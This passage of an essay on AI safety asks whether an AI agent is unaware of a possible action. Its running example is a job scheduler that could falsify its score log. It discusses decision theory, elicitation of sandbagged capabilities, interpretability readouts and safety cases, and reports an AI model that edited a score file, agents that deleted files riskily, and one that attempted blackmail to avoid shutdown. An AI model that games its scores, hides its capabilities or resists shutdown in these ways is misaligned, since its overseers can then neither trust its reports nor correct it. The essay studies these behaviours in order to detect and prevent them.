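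In this theory, the agent believes after every discovery that its picture is complete, however often it has been surprised. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds a possible result called "none of the above". With two actions and two known results, there are then 3² = 9 states, of which the agent can fully describe four. If it discovers a third result, there are 4² = 16 states and it can fully describe nine, so the number it can't fully describe rises from five to seven.

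The number of such states doesn't determine how likely the agent considers further surprises. Each newly explored region of the Earth left less to explore, while the discovery of the structure of DNA opened up new questions. Karni and Vierø therefore let the agent's sense of its own ignorance shrink, grow or stay the same after a discovery.

They also let the agent give a utility to the unknown result, which is low if it fears the unknown and high if it finds it exciting. Suppose the scheduler can use an unfamiliar command that gives a score of 85 nine times in ten, and otherwise leads to something it can't imagine. If u is the utility of the unknown result, the command is worth

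0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × u = 76.5 + 0.1u.

The scheduler prefers this to a certain 80 if u is above 35. One scheduler could therefore explore while another with the same awareness and the same probabilities does not. The model applies to unknown results of known actions, and Karni and Vierø leave anticipating new actions to later work.

### What the agent does with the discovery

A scheduler that discovers the log edit may still decide against it, as the scrupulous scheduler did. Suppose it gives the edit a probability p of success, with the same scores as before (100 for success, 0 for failure and 80 for honest work). It also values an accurate log, and loses d whenever it makes a false entry. It edits the log if

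100p − d > 80.

| Cost of a false entry to the scheduler (d) | Value of an edit that is 95% likely to succeed | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | Edit the log |
| 10 | 85 | Edit the log |
| 30 | 65 | Work honestly |

If d is above 20, honest work is better even when the edit is certain to succeed. This is an example of Soares's first solution, and a more capable scheduler with the same values would reach the same conclusion. But if the reward for a successful edit rose to 200, d would have to be above 120, and the scheduler must keep valuing accurate records when it reflects on its goals.

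An agent's goals also affect how likely it is to make the discovery. A scheduler that cares only about its score has a reason to study where the score comes from, and each failed attempt to raise the score gives it a reason to try something else. A scheduler that values an accurate log enough gains nothing from finding a way to falsify the log. The agents most likely to misuse a discovery therefore have the most reason to look for it.

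### Building another agent

An agent can keep its own blind spot and still build a system that doesn't have it. Soares gives the example of an AI that decides it isn't clever enough for a task and writes another AI to do it. The first AI may not copy the parts of its own thinking that detect and stop deception. Leaving them out isn't itself deceptive, so a mechanism that looks for deceptive thoughts may not react. Soares mentions this as a reason to study how to make an AI want to pass its limitations on to its successors.

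Suppose the scheduler's planning model contains no file commands, and the scheduler builds a second planner for a new group of machines. The second planner will have the same gap if the scheduler copies its own planning model, but not if it builds the model from the machines' manuals, which describe file commands. In that case, the scheduler would have got round the restriction without trying to, since it didn't know there was one.

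The new system can also gain a concept the scheduler lacked if it learns from text that the designers never filtered. A gap due to limited search may disappear if the new system has more computing time. An exact copy of the scheduler would be safer, but it may still receive new instructions, tools or permissions.

If each new system has a 90 percent chance of inheriting the gap from the one before, the gap has about a 35 percent chance (0.9¹⁰) of lasting through ten generations. The designers can't improve those odds by asking the scheduler to pass on its unawareness of log edits, because the request would make it aware of them. They could instead require every new system to use approved training data and an approved list of commands, without explaining what is missing. The scheduler would have to follow that rule even when a longer list would help it build a better planner.

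## How could anyone tell that a system is unaware of a kind of action?

An operator could ask the scheduler whether it has ever considered editing its log, but the question itself would make the scheduler aware of that action. The answer may also be unreliable, because a scheduler hiding its plans would claim that the idea was new to it.

Because the scheduler is software, the operator can partly avoid this problem by questioning a copy and then deleting it, which leaves the working scheduler unchanged. But the copy's answer shows what a scheduler considers once someone has raised the subject, not what the original was considering while it assigned jobs. An open question, such as "List every way your score could rise", doesn't name the log, but it prompts a search that the scheduler may never have made on its own, so a copy that lists log edits has shown only that it can find them when prompted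 to look.

### Experiments with people

Economists face the same problem with human subjects, and one solution is to create unawareness instead of detecting it. In *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, Ma and Schipper (2017) had participants choose repeatedly between a sure amount and a lottery, in three phases. The first and third phases were the same for everyone. In the second, some participants faced an ordinary lottery, while others faced lotteries whose possible outcomes they didn't fully know. The experimenters could compare the groups' third-phase choices without asking anyone about a missing outcome. *Past experience of uncertainty affects risk aversion* (2016) reports that this exposure can change how much risk people take afterwards, so a subject who has been through such a test may no longer behave like one who hasn't.

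Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Bayesianism: Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events*, measured what people expected without naming the surprise.

1. An assistant drew 20 balls from an urn, putting each one back. The urn held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, but participants saw only the draws.
2. Participants estimated the probability of each prize they had seen. The two estimates didn't have to add up to 100 percent, so anyone who expected another prize could leave room for it.
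3. The experimenters brought out a second urn, revealed a new prize of 15 or 375 tokens, and poured the contents into the first urn.
4. Participants estimated the probabilities of all three prizes.

Before the surprise, 334 of the 344 participants gave estimates that left no room for a third prize. This was reasonable for 151 participants, because the experimenters had told them that the urn contained only two prizes. But the experimenters had warned the other 193 that they might add new prizes, and only 6 of them left any room. After the surprise, participants lowered their estimates for both original prizes and kept the ratio between them roughly constant, as Karni and Vierø's theory predicts. In another version, *Revising Beliefs in Light of the Unforeseen*, by Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, limits this finding to surprises that leave part of the old world in place.

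The method avoids mentioning the new prize, but it can't distinguish a person who never thought of a third prize from one who thought of it and gave it no chance. Becker and colleagues count both as not foreseeing it. The warned participants weren't strictly unaware, since they had just heard that new prizes were possible. Some may also have been estimating the urn as it stood. The method would likewise fail to distinguish the unaware version of the scheduler from the version that is certain an edit would fail.

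In a second experiment, the researchers asked 174 people directly how many marbles in an urn had colours they hadn't yet seen. After 30 draws, about a third still expected some such marbles. The two experiments differ in several ways, but part of the contrast with the 6 people in 193 probably comes from the question itself, which raises the possibility of unseen colours.

### Comparing copies of the scheduler

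Watching the scheduler work also can't show whether it is unaware of editing logs as a possible action. All five of the schedulers compared at the start could leave the logs untouched for a month, and so could one that has planned an edit and is waiting until nobody checks.

Operators can learn more by experimenting with copies of the system. Suppose they run 1,000 copies with write access for a day as usual, and another 1,000 with a job note mentioning that the log is an editable text file.

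| Copies that edit without the note | Copies that edit with the note | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 300 | Many copies already had the edit in view |
| 0 | 300 | Many copies were probably unaware, and edit the log once aware |
| 0 | 0 | The copies may be doubtful, certain, scrupulous or concealing, and may have been unaware before the note |

Only the second result is good evidence of unawareness, and even then some copies may have read the note as permission. It should also worry the operators most, because it shows that one sentence can make an honest scheduler dishonest. The third result is more reassuring about safety but provides almost no evidence about whether the scheduler was unaware.

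### Knowing about a risk and acting on it

In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a tester can't safely conclude that an agent doesn't know about something just because it never takes account of it while it works. They built three tests from the same 328 cases, in which language-model agents had acted riskily while using simulated tools. In one case, a user with a nearly full disk asked for help, and the agent deleted files without checking whether they mattered.

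In the knowledge test, the model was given a general description of the case and asked whether the action was risky. In the identification test, it was given the full record of what an agent had done and asked the same question. In the execution test, it took over just before the risky step and chose what to do next. It passed only if another language model gave its behaviour the highest safety score.

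| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | Execution with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% |

All nine models scored above 98 percent on knowledge, about 60 to 88 percent on identification, and about 5 to 26 percent on execution. The gap between identification and execution was no smaller in more capable models.

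The figures exaggerate the gap somewhat. Tang and colleagues chose cases in which agents had already gone wrong, so the low execution scores don't represent ordinary work. Every case was risky, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would have scored 100 percent on the first two tests. The models date from 2023 to January 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the last column shows that general safety instructions roughly tripled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score and had an even larger effect on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which is hard to explain if the models simply lacked the knowledge.

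A system can know something without using it when it acts, so its behavior is weak evidence that it lacks knowledge. A scheduler that deletes its log to free space may be able to explain, if asked, why deleting a log is a bad idea. Similarly, a scheduler that has never edited the log to raise its score may know how to do it.

### Training a model to show what it can do

Testers can also train a model on a task to see whether a skill appears. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) checked how well this works in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding skills in models. They trained the models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For example, a coding model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password.

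On tasks that required a long answer, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject also restored performance on others, even when each had its own password. In a small test with artificial tasks, training also restored the skill in models that had learned to hide it from the start of their training, but this took two to four times as much data.

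Training was less reliable when the researchers had no good demonstrations and could only reward correct answers. They still recovered most of the coding skill, but had less success in mathematics, where the locked model found too few correct solutions for the reward to reinforce. A tester who rewards the scheduler for raising its score by any means could fail in the same way if no copy tries an edit.

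Since then, researchers have found ways to bring out hidden skills without retraining the model. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal activity while it runs, and reports that it worked as well as further training on eleven password-locked models. On three models that another group had locked, the method recovered 99, 94 and 44 percent of the hidden performance, so a tester who used only this method would have badly underestimated the third model.

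To make a harder test for elicitation methods, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) adds circuit breaking to a password lock, so that a missing password changes the model's internal activity as well as its answers. In all these experiments, though, the researchers know that a skill is there because they hid it. When a method finds nothing in an ordinary model, the skill may be absent or the method may have missed it.

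Demonstrating a log edit to the scheduler also makes it aware of such edits, so training can't reveal whether it had thought of them beforehand. But training can show how much the scheduler lacked. If it learns the edit from one demonstration, it almost certainly had every concept it needed. A missing concept or missing facts become more plausible if it still fails after thousands of demonstrations, as the models trained on filtered biology data did for a long time.

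### Reading what the model is considering

Testers can look for a plan in a system's written reasoning without asking the system about it. If the scheduler writes "I could change the finishing times", it has thought of the edit. But it may have considered the edit even if it writes nothing about it. In September 2026, OpenAI reported lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, which means that overseers can learn less about that model from its reasoning.

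Testers can also look inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method at Anthropic for reading which words a model is ready to use, whether or not it goes on to use them. If h is the model's internal activity at one point in a text and one layer of its processing, the readout is

softmax(W × norm(J × h)).

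J is the average effect, over a thousand prompts, that small changes at that layer have on the model's final layer at the same point in the text and later. Norm rescales the result, W converts it into a score for each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The words with the largest shares form a short list that a person can read.

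These words matter to the model's reasoning. When a model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout contained "spider", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

One example closely resembles the scheduler. Someone asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead of the system. As it wrote the false values, the word "manipulation" appeared in the readout.

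The method also shows the problem with testing a system by mentioning the action. Gurnee and colleagues asked models to copy out a sentence, sometimes also telling them to think about or ignore an unrelated subject. Without such an instruction, the subject almost never appeared in the readout. It appeared more often when models were told to ignore it, though less often than when they were told to think about it. A bare mention could make the subject appear almost as often as an instruction to concentrate on it. An operator who adds "ignore the scoring log" to the scheduler's instructions may therefore put the log into the scheduler's thinking.

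Intervening on the readout can reveal reasons for good behaviour that the behaviour itself doesn't show. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, which shows that some of its restraint had depended on recognising a test.

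Finding a plan in the readout is much easier than establishing that the model has no plan. Gurnee and colleagues give several reasons why a harmful plan might not appear. A model can carry out a well-practised behaviour without the readout showing the words for it. In one of their examples, a model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" appeared in the readout only when someone asked when the events took place. The method also reads one vocabulary item at a time, so it may miss an idea that takes more than one to express. And it lists words without showing how the model connects them.

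The missing connections seriously limit what the list can show about the scheduler. "Log", "write" and "score" may all appear on it on an ordinary day, because the scheduler reads the log, writes files and receives a score. The list would look much the same whether or not the scheduler had combined them into a plan.

A long run of readouts with no sign of the scheduler considering an edit can still put a limit on how often it does so, if operators know how often the method detects such thoughts. If the method detects half of them and finds none in 100,000 jobs, the operators can be 95 percent confident that the scheduler considers an edit less than about once in 16,700 jobs. At 1,000 jobs a day, that could still be once every 17 days. To measure the detection rate, they would need cases in which the scheduler was known to be considering an edit. The easiest way to get those is to give copies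 of the scheduler prompts that mention edits, but thoughts that arise unprompted may be harder to detect.

### Arguing that a system can't do it

Developers sometimes have to write a safety case, a document that justifies their claim that a system is safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of argument they can use. In an inability argument, developers claim that the system couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if it tried. Other arguments rely on controls around the system or on its trustworthiness.

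Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) developed a template for arguing that an AI system can't cause harm through cyberattacks. Developers first describe how the system could cause such harm. For each way, they choose tasks that a dangerous system should be able to do, set the test conditions, and connect the results to the main claim. If the system fails the tasks after developers have seriously tried to bring out its abilities, it probably can't cause the harm.

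The strength of the argument depends on how good that attempt is. According to Greenblatt and colleagues, Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous biological and cyber skills by training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. In their own experiments, password-locked models trained on a weaker model's demonstrations often performed well below what they could do with the password, so the researchers consider such tests less conclusive. They also warn that training a model on a task doesn't reveal what it could do with new tools or after much more training.

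An inability argument therefore no longer holds once the system or its surroundings change. A new version, a new tool, a better way of bringing out hidden skills, or the discovery of an untested route to the harm can each invalidate earlier test results.

For the scheduler, the operators could make three different claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| The scheduler can't change the log | Copies that know the whole plan, and try everything, fail | A change in permissions, a new tool or a newly found route |
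| It lacks the concepts for the plan | Copies fail after explanations and many demonstrations | New training, an upgrade or an explanation that works |
| It has the concepts but hasn't combined them | No sign of the plan in its reasoning or readouts over many jobs | Any remark, or any job that brings the idea to mind |

The first is an ordinary inability argument. The operators can test it openly, because it is supposed to hold even if the scheduler knows everything about the log. They can tell a copy of the scheduler how the score works, reward it for changing the log, and let it look for indirect ways to do so, such as starting a program under another account.

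The second claim is also about inability, but it would be false for a scheduler built on a capable language model. A copy of the scheduler told to change a finishing time in a text file would write the command. The third claim is not about inability, since the scheduler could carry out the plan as soon as it thought of it.

After an upgrade, the operators would have to confirm that the log was still read-only and let copies of the new version search again for ways around the restriction. Clean readouts from the old version would be very weak evidence of what the new one considers.
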